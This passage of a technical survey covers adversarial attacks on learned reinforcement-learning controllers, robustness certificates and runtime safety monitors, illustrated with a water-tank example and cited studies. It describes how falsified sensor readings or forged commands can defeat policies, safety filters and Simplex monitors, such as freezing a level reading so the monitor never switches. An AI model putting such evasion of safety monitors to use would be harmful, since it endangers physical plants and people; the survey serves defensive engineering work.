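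| Walker2d | 281 | 5,180 | 2,359 | 3,791 | 3,442 and 4,981 |
| Ant | 3,196 | 68 | 2,408 | −637 | 1,487 and 2,757 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,839 | 2,026 | 3,504 | 1,566 | 4,647 and 3,584 |

No defence was best on every robot. On Ant, the 2020 penalty with PPO had the highest worst-case return, although it needed 10 million training steps and VALT needed 3 million. Nakanishi and colleagues nevertheless emphasise their results on Ant, along with those on HalfCheetah. The same penalty did very well on Walker2d with SAC but failed there with PPO. The learning method can matter more than the defence. On Hopper, SAC with no defence earned 2,979 in its worst case, more than any defended PPO policy.

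The Walker2d result also shows that a weak attack can make a policy look more robust than it is. The penalised PPO policy earned a return of 4,323 undisturbed and 4,097 under the strongest attack from 2020, so it would have looked almost immune at the time. A learned attacker cut its return to 281. A better attacker could lower every figure in the table in the same way.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies trained against attacks of one fixed strength resisted attacks of about that strength but did poorly against much weaker or stronger ones. Training with randomly chosen strengths protected policies against a wider range of attacks, but less well.

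The paper's method adjusts the attack strength to the situation. If the only route to the goal crosses a narrow bridge, a strong attack on the bridge makes the task impossible, and the policy learns nothing from failing. The training attacker must therefore leave the policy able to achieve at least the best return possible under the worst attack, plus a fraction α of the difference between that return and the best return without an attack. For example, if those returns are 20 and 100 and α is 0.6, a return of at least 68 must remain achievable. Policies trained with α at 0.6 did better than both alternatives at every attack strength tested and without an attack. The experiments cover one robot, HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting, so it is too early to say whether the method would help with other controlled systems.

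### Changing what an image shows

When a policy acts on camera images, researchers usually limit how much an attack may change each pixel. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that recent defences look strong largely because of this limit. Even if each pixel changes by 15 brightness levels out of 255, a pedestrian is still visible in the same place, so a defence that removes noise can recover the scene. They tested realistic images with altered content, such as a crossing with the pedestrian removed.

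In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, an ordinary policy scored 34.1 without an attack. A policy with a noise-removing defence scored at least 28.5 under every pixel-limited attack in the comparison. Under the realistic false images, it scored 21.8 when the images stayed close to the true sequence of events and 10.6 when they showed a consistent but imaginary sequence. In a driving simulator, an ordinary policy scored 40.3 without an attack. Under the imaginary sequence, the undefended policy scored 6.2 and the five defended policies scored between 0.6 and 6.2, so none of the defences helped.

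Sun and colleagues assume a powerful attacker who knows the policy and its defences and sees the true state at every step. But the result points to a limit that better training cannot remove. If the false image is identical to a real image of an empty crossing, any policy that relies on that image alone must treat both the same way, so it cannot both drive on at empty crossings and be safe from this attack.

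Memory helps an agent detect false images only if they contradict earlier ones, as when a pedestrian vanishes between two frames. It doesn't help if the false images show a consistent imaginary drive. According to Sun and colleagues, an agent could detect the imaginary drive if it received even one true observation before the attack succeeded. An independent sensor, such as radar, could provide that observation.

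### Policies with safety limits

Some designers train the policy to maximise its return while keeping a separate measure of unsafe behaviour, such as time spent speeding, below a set limit. An attacker may aim only to raise that measure, and the attack may not show up in the return.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested such policies in five simulated tasks. In a driving task, the safety cost was the number of steps above 10 kilometres an hour. Under attack, its average rose from 0.01 to 11.93 steps per run, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. In a drone task, the safety cost rose from 9 to 256 as the attack grew stronger, but the return also rose, from 829 to 964, so an operator who watched only the return would have concluded that the drone was improving.

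The attacker in these tests had no access to the policy's weights and never queried it. It learned to attack from 20 recorded runs of safe behaviour and from its own practice in a matching simulator. Keeping a policy's weights secret is therefore weak protection if recordings of its behaviour are available. On a small real robot driving around an indoor track, the attack altered the numbers a network had extracted from the camera image and motion sensors. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, but never under random changes within the same limit.

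Fan and colleagues also attacked policies produced by two kinds of robust training. The table gives the average safety cost per run in three of the simulated tasks.

| Training | Car on a circle | Drone on a circle | Drone on a straight course |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Falsified observations during training (three versions) | 65.1 to 71.9 | 29.1 to 46.7 | 108.2 to 259.2 |
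| Penalty on changes in the action distribution (best of three versions) | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Training on falsified observations protected the car against random errors but only slightly against this attack, and it left the drone on the straight course less safe than with no defence. The penalty reduced the cost in every task but also made the policies less useful. On the straight course, the undisturbed return fell from 1,137 to 553, and Fan and colleagues excluded one penalised version because its return was almost zero. The car's cost of 0.8 also depends on what the attacker knows. With access to the policy's gradients, which show how its output responds to each input, the attack raised the cost to 7.5. Each combination of task and defence had only one trained policy, so the differences between versions may be partly due to chance.

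Caution also helped, even without robust training. In a fifth task, a car had to stay within a corridor and a speed limit. Policies that drove more slowly had no violations under the smaller attack budgets, and at the largest budget their safety costs were between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the faster policy. A policy that stays well inside its limits can take some wrong actions before it crosses them. The slower policies had lower undisturbed returns, between 721 and 794, compared with 853 for the faster policy.

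### When the attacker alters the action

So far the plant has carried out whatever action the policy chose. If the attacker controls a command channel instead, the policy sees the true state but the actuator may do something else. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proposed two versions of this problem. In the probabilistic version, the attacker's action replaces the policy's with probability α at each step. In the noisy version, the plant carries out a mixture of the two at every step:

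executed action = (1 − α) × policy's action + α × attacker's action

The probabilistic version describes sudden interruptions, such as an occasional forged command or a shove to a robot, while the noisy version describes a steady disturbance, such as a constant force on a robot's arm or a pump that always delivers a little more than commanded.

In the tank, suppose α is 0.1 and the attacker always asks for full power. In the noisy version, the water settles about 3.6 centimetres too high under the hand-written rule. In the probabilistic version, the water averages the same height but rises in jumps. One forged command at a depth of one metre adds 10 centimetres within a minute, and two in a row add 19. A designer worried about overflow would therefore train for the probabilistic version.

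Altered actions are easier to handle in theory than false observations because the policy still knows the state. In the probabilistic version, the best achievable value satisfies

V(s) = (1 − α) maxₐ Q(s,a) + α minₐ Q(s,a)

where Q(s,a) is the value of carrying out action a in state s and continuing from there. Only one side acts at each step, so the policy gains nothing by being unpredictable, and some deterministic policy is optimal. In the noisy version, both actions combine in the same step, and the best policy may have to be random.

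In the three-state ring, false observations are harder to tolerate than altered actions. The ordinary best policy earns nothing when its observations are false, but it still earns 90 from every starting point when it sees the true state and the attacker replaces one action in ten.

Tessler and colleagues tested both versions on simulated robots. The training made the policies more robust and also improved their performance when nothing disturbed the robots, as the 2020 penalty did for the humanoid. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues used similar training, with an opponent that acts directly on the environment, but their aim was to handle changes in mass or friction rather than forged commands.

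There is less published evidence on deliberately altered commands than on false observations. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, calls false observations one of the most extensively studied forms of attack. Nakanishi and colleagues note that studies of altered actions often assume noise-like errors. According to the 2021 paper on learned attackers, Tan and colleagues used attacks on actions during training in 2020. Schott and colleagues designed their adjustable attacks for both false observations and changes in the plant's behaviour, but tested only false observations.

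The choice of α also limits what this training can cover. In the earlier example, an attacker added 0.3 of full power to every pump command. When the policy asks for half power, the noisy version reproduces that attack only if α is 0.6, which leaves the policy with 40 per cent of its influence over the pump. With α at 0.1, training covers an increase of only 0.05 of full power. If α is 1, as when Stuxnet's code took over the valves, the policy has no influence and training cannot help.

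A policy with memory can counter a steady offset better than the hand-written rule, which lets the water settle at 1.2 metres. A controller that keeps lowering its command while the water is too high would bring the level back to one metre, with a command of 0.2. But this works only if the level reading is true. If the attacker also falsifies the reading so that it stays at one metre, the controller has nothing to correct. Neither kind of action-robust training prepares a policy for this, because both assume it sees the true state.

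## Proving how much disturbance a policy can withstand

A test shows only how a policy performs against the attacks tried, and a stronger attack may appear later, as happened with the penalised Walker2d policy. A robustness certificate is a proof that performance stays above a stated level under every attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet devised.

### What a certificate guarantees

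The pump rule is simple enough to certify by hand. Let d[k] be the height of the water above one metre and e[k] the error in the reading. Leaving noise aside,

d[k+1] = 0.7d[k] − 0.2e[k]

Suppose the water starts at one metre and the error never exceeds 5 centimetres. Each minute the attacker can push the water up by at most 1 centimetre, while the loop removes 30 per cent of the existing deviation. The push and the correction balance at a deviation of 3.3 centimetres, so the water never rises further, however the attacker varies the error.

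A neural network has no fixed ratio between error and command, so this argument doesn't work for it. Researchers instead calculate limits on the network's output, or add random noise to its observations and use statistics.

Certificates also differ in what they guarantee. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines an action certificate as the largest change to an observation that leaves the chosen action the same, and a return certificate as a lower limit on the return of a whole run under attack. An action certificate doesn't show that the action is good. A policy that runs a pump at half power regardless of its sensor readings would have a perfect action certificate, even if half power were the wrong setting.

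If the environment contains no randomness and every action in a run is certified not to change, the return cannot change. But *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) points out that a single uncertified step can make this guarantee useless. In Pong, for example, the paddle's movements hardly matter while the ball is flying away. A certificate for the return itself can tolerate changed actions at such moments.

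*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) looks for the largest change in the sensors' behaviour that keeps the loss below a level the operator would accept. In the main version of the problem, the change stays fixed once chosen, which fits a sensor that has drifted out of calibration better than an attacker who adapts.

### Calculating limits on the network's output

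*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) presents CARRL, a method that starts from a trained network that estimates the value of each available action. Given a sensor reading and the largest error it might contain, CARRL works out the range of possible true states and calculates a lower limit on each action's value over that range. It then picks the action with the highest lower limit.

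Suppose a robot can turn left or go straight, and its reading of an obstacle's position may be wrong. Across all the possible positions, the network's estimated value ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 for turning left and from 0.5 to 0.7 for going straight. An ordinary policy turns left if that has the higher value at the reported position. CARRL goes straight because the worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for turning left. Neither action can be worth more than 0.9, so CARRL gives a certificate that going straight is at most 0.4 worse than the best action for the true position.

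The calculation passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. A typical unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. CARRL bounds this function between two parallel straight lines, which are 0.75 apart if the input can be anywhere between −1 and 3. Straight lines are easy to combine across layers, but the resulting range is wider than the true one. Doubling the input range doubles the gap between the lines, so the certificate weakens as the assumed error grows.

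In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, an attacker who could change each observed number by 0.075 cut the average score from 200, the maximum, to 105. CARRL restored the score to 200 when it assumed errors of up to 0.1. CARRL took 0.68 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.24 for the ordinary policy. In a collision-avoidance task, a robot that assumed very large errors moved away from the other vehicle and never reached its goal. To avoid some of this excess caution, the engineer can set a separate limit for each input, including zero for any the attacker can't reach.

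The certificate concerns the network's own estimates of value, which Everett and colleagues assume training has made correct. They note that very cautious actions can take the robot into situations the network never learned about. The estimates also hold only if the policy sees the true state after the current step, so the certificate covers only one decision under attack.

### Hiding the attack in noise

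Suppose the tank's controller uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to each reading before passing it to the policy. If an attacker subtracts 5 centimetres from one reading, the distribution of possible noisy readings still overlaps the original by 80 per cent, so the change cannot alter the probability of any outcome by more than 20 percentage points. This limit holds for any policy, so nobody has to analyse the network to prove it.

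Wu and colleagues use it to certify single actions. At each step, their method averages the network's value estimates over many noisy copies of the observation and picks the action with the highest average. The action stays the same for any change smaller than

r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and q₁ and q₂ are the average values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. If q₁ is 0.8 and q₂ is 0.4, r is 0.55σ. Increasing σ also brings q₁ and q₂ closer together, so the best noise level depends on the task.

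Wu and colleagues certify a minimum return by calculating which actions an attacker with a given budget could induce at each step, following every resulting branch, and taking the lowest return they find. The method works only in environments without randomness, and the number of branches grows quickly.

In a comparison of nine training methods on Pong, the 2020 penalty on large reactions produced policies certified to withstand the largest disturbances when training used calculated bounds instead of a search. A different method did best in Freeway. Some policies that scored the same under attack had very different certificates.

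### A guarantee for the whole run

Kumar and colleagues add one random draw to each observation and certify the return directly. Suppose the policy reaches a chosen return with probability at least p when there is noise but no attack. Under any attack of total size B, it still reaches that return with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

B is the Euclidean length of all the attacker's changes over the whole run. When p is 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645, so the guaranteed probability is Φ(0.645), or 0.74, if B equals σ, and Φ(−0.355), or 0.36, if B is twice σ.

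| Probability without an attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The formula resembles earlier results for image classifiers, but a controller faces an attacker who can watch its actions, infer something about the noise and adjust the next change. Kumar and colleagues proved that even this attacker can do no more harm, in the worst case, than one who uses the whole budget on a single number in the first observation.

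A one-step game shows why the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about the task. The policy wins if the noisy reading is below a threshold 1.645σ above the true value, which happens 95 per cent of the time. An attacker who raises the reading by σ cuts the margin to 0.645σ, so the policy wins 74 per cent of the time, which is exactly the value the formula gives.

The engineer estimates p by running the policy many times with noise. If 9,540 of 10,000 runs reach the target, p is at least 0.95 with 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee is statistical, and if the runs were simulated, it applies to the simulator. For the pole-balancing task, which gives one point for each step the pole stays up, Kumar and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the probability of surviving to each of the 200 steps and added the results. In both this task and a version of Pong that ends after one goal,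 the guaranteed average scores were higher than the scores undefended policies achieved under attack.

### Certifying the average return

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) calculates in one step a lower limit on the average return. It uses returns from noisy runs to find how low the average could fall if an attacker made the bad runs more likely and the good ones less likely. The attacker's budget and the noise limit how far the probabilities can shift, and finding the lowest average is a convex problem.

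They tested the method on pole balancing, Freeway and Mountain Car, a task in which a car must climb out of a valley. They used 1,000 runs to solve the problem and 10,000 more to certify the answer with 99 per cent confidence. Their limits were higher than those of Kumar and colleagues, especially on Freeway, although the advantage shrank as the noise increased. In the one-step game, an attacker can reach Kumar and colleagues' limit for every target return at once, so the gain presumably comes from how the two methods handle a limited number of runs.

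ReCePS also covers a budget measured as the sum of the absolute changes. The Euclidean certificate still holds under this budget, because the Euclidean length is never larger than that sum, and it may give a stronger guarantee. Suppose 95 per cent of noisy runs return 100, the rest return 0, and the budget is half of σ. The limit ReCePS uses for summed changes guarantees an average return of about 75, whereas the Euclidean formula of Kumar and colleagues guarantees 87.

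The method can also certify a policy against altered actions, with the number of altered actions as the budget. The policy deliberately takes a bad action now and then, so the recorded runs include the consequences. If it does so one time in ten, an attacker who forces one bad action can make any particular outcome at most ten times as likely. One forced action could therefore raise a failure rate of 1 per cent to at most 10 per cent, but two could raise it to 100 per cent. Mu and colleagues use a more refined calculation than this. In the pole-balancing task, taking bad actions more often made the policy more robust to attack.

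### Training policies to avoid risk

These methods certify a policy that someone has already trained. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, asked whether training a policy to avoid risk would raise its certified limit. They extended ReCePS to score a policy by

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

where G is the return, E is the average over runs, and β is negative. This is roughly the average return minus a penalty for variation. With β at −0.6, a policy that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability scores 0.43 instead of its average of 0.5. A more negative β means more aversion to risk.

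They trained policies with different values of β on three tasks: a spacecraft-landing game called Lunar Lander (noise standard deviation 0.05), the pole-balancing task (0.2) and a machine-maintenance problem (0.5). In Lunar Lander, where the budgets ran from 0 to 1, the certified limit rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The same rise and fall appeared in the other two tasks, and also when the policies were scored by average return alone.

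The maintenance problem suggests a reason. A machine has ten levels of wear, and a repair costs 2, or 5 if the machine has reached the last level. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold. Risk-averse training lowers the threshold, and Li and colleagues argue that a wrong wear reading then changes the policy's decision less often. If the threshold is too low, unnecessary repairs add to the cost.

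Risk-averse training helped most at large budgets, where smoothing offers little protection. In Lunar Lander, a budget of 0.3 is already six times the noise, and the formula of Kumar and colleagues would reduce a probability of 0.95 to about 7 in a million. The differences between policies at such budgets probably reflect how bad their worst runs are, which depends more on the policy's caution than on the noise.

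### How small the certified budgets are

The smoothing budget covers the whole run, so the longer the run, the smaller the steady bias it can cover. With noise of 10 centimetres, the steady 5-centimetre bias that the tank's cumulative-sum test lets through reaches a total size of σ after four readings. Over a day of 1,440 readings, the same budget covers a steady bias of only 2.6 millimetres. The hand calculation for the pump rule covers a 5-centimetre error however long the run lasts, because it uses the equations of the plant and the controller.

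Kumar and colleagues ran into this problem in the full game of Pong, which continues until one side scores 21 goals. Their certificate was too weak to be useful there because the formula must also hold for tasks in which one early change ruins everything afterwards, whereas each round of Pong depends only slightly on the one before. Wu and colleagues follow every branch, which avoids adding up the budget over time, but in Pong this gave useful limits only for very small changes.

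Raising the noise increases the budget but makes the policy worse. In the tank, 10 centimetres of noise in the readings makes the true depth vary as much as the watermark described earlier does. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that, with no attack, smoothing cut the success rate to about 65 per cent for all the policies tested. The researchers therefore recommend running the policy without the noise, but then the certificate no longer applies to the policy in use.

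Training with the smoothing noise can reduce the loss of reward. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) found that earlier smoothed policies earned low rewards even without an attack, and that tests with weak attacks had overstated their robustness. Under the strongest attack, policies trained with its two methods earned 2.52 and 1.80 times the reward of the best earlier smoothed policies. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) also adds noise during training, aiming for certificates that cover larger disturbances.

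None of these certificates helps much when an attacker replaces a sensor's reading. If the level reading stays frozen at one metre while the water rises, the error grows with the water and soon exceeds any small error bound. Secure state estimation can handle this case if enough other sensors are still accurate. An engineer could combine it with a certified policy. For example, if the estimator guarantees the depth to within 5 centimetres, CARRL can use that figure as its assumed error.

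## Limiting the learned controller at run time

Engineers can also limit what an unproven policy can do to the plant. In runtime assurance, a separate program checks the policy's commands while the plant is running and overrides any that could lead to harm.

### Simplex: a monitor and a verified fallback

The best-known arrangement, Simplex, dates from the 1990s. An untrusted controller normally runs the plant, while a monitor checks the plant's state and hands control to a simpler fallback controller if the plant gets too close to danger. Engineers must verify the fallback and the switching rule, but not the untrusted controller. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend Simplex for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models, because nobody can fully specify or analyse how such a model will behave.

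For the tank, the fallback could run the pump at half power. This returns the water to one metre from any depth without using the level sensor, but it can't respond to a leak.

The switching rule depends on three sets of states, which *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) defines for a mobile-phone network. The safe set contains every state the operator accepts. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can bring the plant back without leaving the safe set. The trigger set contains the states in which the monitor keeps the untrusted controller in charge, and the monitor switches to the fallback when the state leaves this set. The trigger set must lie within the recoverable set, which lies within the safe set.

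Suppose the tank overflows at 1.5 metres, the monitor checks the depth once a minute, and the pump takes a minute to respond to a new command. If the pump is at full power when the monitor switches, it keeps running at full power for another minute. In that minute the water can rise from 1.44 metres to just under 1.5, so 1.44 metres is the edge of the recoverable set. The water can also rise for a minute between checks, so the monitor has to switch at any reading above 1.38 metres. If the monitor waited for 1.5, it would accept a reading just below that, the next reading would be 1.55, and the water would peak at almost 1.6 metres. According to Al-Eryani, confusing the safe set with the recoverable set is a common error.

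The calculation also depends on how well the engineers know the plant. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. The monitor predicted where the current command would take the robot and switched if the fallback could not recover from there. To create faults, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering. In a simulation that used the same simplified equations as the safety proof, looking 0.05 seconds ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs. The real robot needed much earlier warning:

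| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest deviation of the real robot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.68 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Jäger and colleagues let a neural network trained to imitate a human driver steer the robot around an urban test track, with the monitor's look-ahead set to 0.6 seconds. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path in all three runs, and the monitor intervened about once per run. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, in a control cycle of 50 milliseconds. But the researchers chose the 0.6 seconds by experiment, so the proof for the simplified equations does not extend to the real robot.

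### Correcting single actions

Simplex takes control away from the policy altogether. A shield only removes unsafe actions from the list the policy can choose from. Suppose the tank's pump now responds at once and has five settings, from off to full power in steps of a quarter. At a depth of 1.45 metres, full power would raise the water to 1.505 metres within a minute, so the shield removes that setting and leaves the other four. (Permission checks on an AI agent's tool calls work in a similar way.)

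When commands can take any value, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, such as 1.5 minus the depth. At every step, a filter picks the command closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

h(x[k+1]) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x[k])

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The distance to the edge may shrink by at most the fraction γ in each step, so the state can approach the edge but not cross it. With γ at 0.2, the filter limits the tank's pump to 85 per cent of full power at 1.3 metres and to 75 per cent at 1.5 metres, which is just enough to hold the water there. A policy that asks for 60 per cent is unaffected at either depth.

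A filter can keep the plant in the safe set and still prevent it from doing its job. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that adding a filter to a controller that reliably reaches its target can create new resting points elsewhere. For example, a robot heading straight for a goal behind an obstacle may stop in front of the obstacle and stay there. Jäger and colleagues list further problems. Near the edge of the safe set, a filter can switch its correction on and off rapidly, which wears out actuators. Sometimes no available command satisfies the condition, and for complicated plants it is hard to find a suitable h.

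### The monitor also reads sensors

All these methods depend on accurate measurements of the state. If an attacker subtracts 30 centimetres from the tank's level readings, the Simplex monitor switches 30 centimetres too late, and the water can reach 1.74 metres. If the attacker freezes the reading at one metre, the monitor never switches. The monitor also can limit only the commands that pass through it. If malicious code sits between the monitor and the pump, as Stuxnet's code sat between the control program and the valves, the monitor may approve one command while the pump receives another.

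Even without an attacker, errors in the estimated state can make a safety filter fail. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) reports that drift in a walking robot's position estimate made a standard barrier filter steer the robot into an obstacle. The paper's filter adds a learned safety margin. *GUARDIAN* (2026) allows for a range of possible states when an attacker targets a learned perception system. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), which is about keeping drones apart, also considers correcting the policy's observations instead of its actions.

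*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) tested false readings on a real drone that had to stay inside a square six metres across. The drone received two sets of position and velocity readings, and the attacker falsified a position in one set. With an ordinary barrier filter, the drone left the square when the attacker froze the position reading, scaled it to a quarter of its true value or shifted it by 1.5 metres. It stayed inside when the attacker added random noise.

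Tan and colleagues' filter works out every state that would fit the readings if at most one of them were false, and accepts only commands that satisfy the barrier condition for all those states. In a tank with two level sensors reading 1 metre and 1.3 metres, it would limit the pump to 85 per cent, as if the higher reading were true. The drone returned to the square and stayed there under every attack. However, the second set of readings was a copy of the first with the attack added in software, so the true readings agreed more closely than those of two separate sensors would. The safety proof also assumes that some command always satisfies the condition for every plausible state, which they say is hard to check in advance. When no command did, they told the drone to stop moving.

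Shields face the same trade-off between safety and progress. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calibrated a shield on data to allow for perception errors, and found that this made a simulated taxiing aircraft safer but sometimes left it with no permitted action. The calibration gives a probability of safety for errors like those in the data, but an attacker can cause other errors. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) tested shields against perception errors chosen by an adversary. In the taxiing task, one shield let the aircraft fail in 27 per cent of runs and left it stuck in 34.5 per cent. A more cautious shield cut failures to 3.5 per cent, but the aircraft got stuck in all the other runs. The same cautious shield kept a pole balanced in 98.5 per cent of runs, so how much caution hinders the controller depends heavily on the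 task.

### How many false channels a monitor can tolerate

Al-Eryani asked when a Simplex monitor can still work if an attacker controls some of its channels. In the network he studied, a learned policy shifts load between cells, the areas that separate antennas serve. Much of the monitor's input comes from reports by handsets, which an attacker can easily own.

Suppose the tank has two level sensors, one of which may be giving a false reading, and they read 1 metre and 1.5 metres. If the first reading is correct, the monitor should leave the policy in control, and if the second is correct, it should already have switched away from it. As with the thermometers earlier, the monitor needs a third sensor to tell which reading is correct.

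Al-Eryani's theorem covers monitors that interrupt the learned controller only when the state has left the trigger set. Such a monitor keeps the plant safe against any q false channels exactly when the safety-relevant output can be worked out after removing any 2q channels. The safety-relevant output, written Hx, contains only the quantities that decide whether the state is safe. The condition is

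|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ supp(CA²z) ∪ …| > 2q for every z with Hz ≠ 0

This is the earlier condition for recovering the full state, except that it covers only the differences z that matter for safety.

For example, the full state of the vehicle with three position sensors and two speedometers can be recovered only if at most one sensor is false. If safety means staying below a speed limit, the monitor can tolerate two false sensors. Successive positions reveal the speed, so any unsafe difference in speed eventually shows on all five sensors. If safety depends on the position, the monitor can still tolerate only one false sensor.

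If the condition holds, the monitor can calculate Hx correctly and switch in time. If it fails, an attacker can make a safe run and an unsafe run produce identical readings, so a monitor that does not switch in the safe run will not switch in the unsafe one either. More computing power or training data would not help. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, had already proved that a closely related condition is enough for a barrier filter to keep a linear plant safe. Al-Eryani adds the proof that a Simplex monitor needs such a condition.

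The theorem assumes no measurement noise, a monitor that switches without delay, and an attacker who keeps to the same channels. The proof that the condition is necessary also assumes that the learned controller can drive the plant into the hidden unsafe state. In a simulated ring network of six cells, the controller could not do this when only one or two cells had actuators.

That network has six channels based on handset reports, plus two trusted counters that base stations calculate themselves and handsets cannot forge. The monitor can tolerate one false channel when every cell must stay below overload, two when only one particular cell matters, and three when only the total load matters. In 78 per cent of 32 simulated networks of different shapes, defining safety by total load raised the number of false channels the monitor could tolerate, but it never did so when the cells formed a one-way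 chain.

### Adding trusted channels

So far any channel might be false, including the trusted counters. If the attacker can falsify only the handset channels, adding one counter to the six-cell network makes a large difference:

| Trusted counters | False channels tolerated, if any channel may be false | False channels tolerated, if only handset channels may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
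| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three counters, the monitor can work out the whole state from the counters alone, so it can tolerate false reports on all six handset channels. With two, it still needs some handset reports. A monitor that reads only messages from other learned agents has no trusted channel, and Al-Eryani proves that it cannot tolerate even one false channel.

The number of tolerable false channels also depends on where the counters are. Two counters in neighbouring cells raised it to two, while two on opposite sides of the ring left it at one. Al-Eryani warns that another network could show the reverse, so an operator has to calculate the best locations. His faster method for checking the condition took about three minutes for a network of 500 cells.

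Operators should examine the decision to call a channel trusted more closely than any other step. A base station may correctly average handset reports that an attacker has chosen. The attacker cannot set that average to any value at will, but the average is still not trustworthy. Al-Eryani therefore also analyses channels that an attacker can shift only by a limited amount. On a scale where a cell is overloaded at 1, his reference network could tolerate a shift of about 0.13 on every handset channel at once.

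### When the readings fit more than one state

If the condition fails, the monitor must handle several states that all fit the readings. Al-Eryani compared five monitors on the six-cell network with two counters. The attacker controlled two channels, one more than the network can tolerate. There was no noise, and a load deviation above 1 was unsafe.

| Monitor | Highest deviation | Switched to the fallback |
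|---|---|---|
| Uses one fitting state, which the attacker can choose | 52.9 | Never |
| Uses the average best fit to all channels (least squares) | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Switches as soon as the fitting states disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Switches when any fitting state leaves the trigger set | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| As above, but uses the states from the start of its observation window | 18.5 | Step 18 |

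The first monitor's estimate fell steadily towards zero while the true load rose to 52.9 times the limit. That figure is so large partly because deviations in the simulated network can grow by almost half at every step. The least-squares monitor switched in time, but this attack was not designed to mislead it, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows that the operator uses least squares.

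Acting on every state that fits is the best of these approaches in theory. Without noise, the true state is always among those that fit, so the monitor switches if the true state leaves the trigger set. This monitor also let the learned controller run eight steps longer than the monitor that switched at the first disagreement did. The monitor in the last row failed because it compared out-of-date states with the trigger set, when it should have carried each one forward to the present first.

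#### What noise changes

With noise, the monitor has to accept every state that fits the readings to within some error. If the noise has a known maximum size, the true state is still among them and the monitor that checks them all remains safe. But the noise also lets in false states, some of which may lie outside the trigger set and cause unnecessary switching. Al-Eryani proves that the monitor avoids this exactly when

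m ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

Here v is the maximum total size of the noise over the observation window, τ is the deviation at which the monitor switches, and τ₀ is the highest deviation at which the operator wants the learned controller to stay in control. The margin m measures how clearly the readings show the least visible safety-relevant difference after any 2q channels are removed. In one example, m is 0.913, τ is 0.3 and τ₀ is 0.2, so the monitor can avoid unnecessary switching if v is below about 0.046.

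Noise that follows a bell curve has no maximum size, so the monitor may occasionally reject the true state and miss a danger, and the guarantee holds only with some probability. The attack on a network that fails the condition works at any noise level, because the two runs still produce the same readings.

An inexact model can also make the network look safer than it is. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 recorded samples, an error of 0.14 per cent raised the calculated number of tolerable false channels from one to three. Some differences between states that were invisible on the remaining channels in the true model showed faintly in the fitted one, so a yes-or-no test counted them as visible. Requiring a minimum margin of 0.001 brought the number back to one. Operators of plants with learned controllers often have only a fitted model, so they should ask for the margin as well as the number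 of channels.

In Al-Eryani's simulations, an attacker whose model was wrong by 1 per cent left a detectable trace 92 per cent of the time.

#### The attacker can still force the fallback

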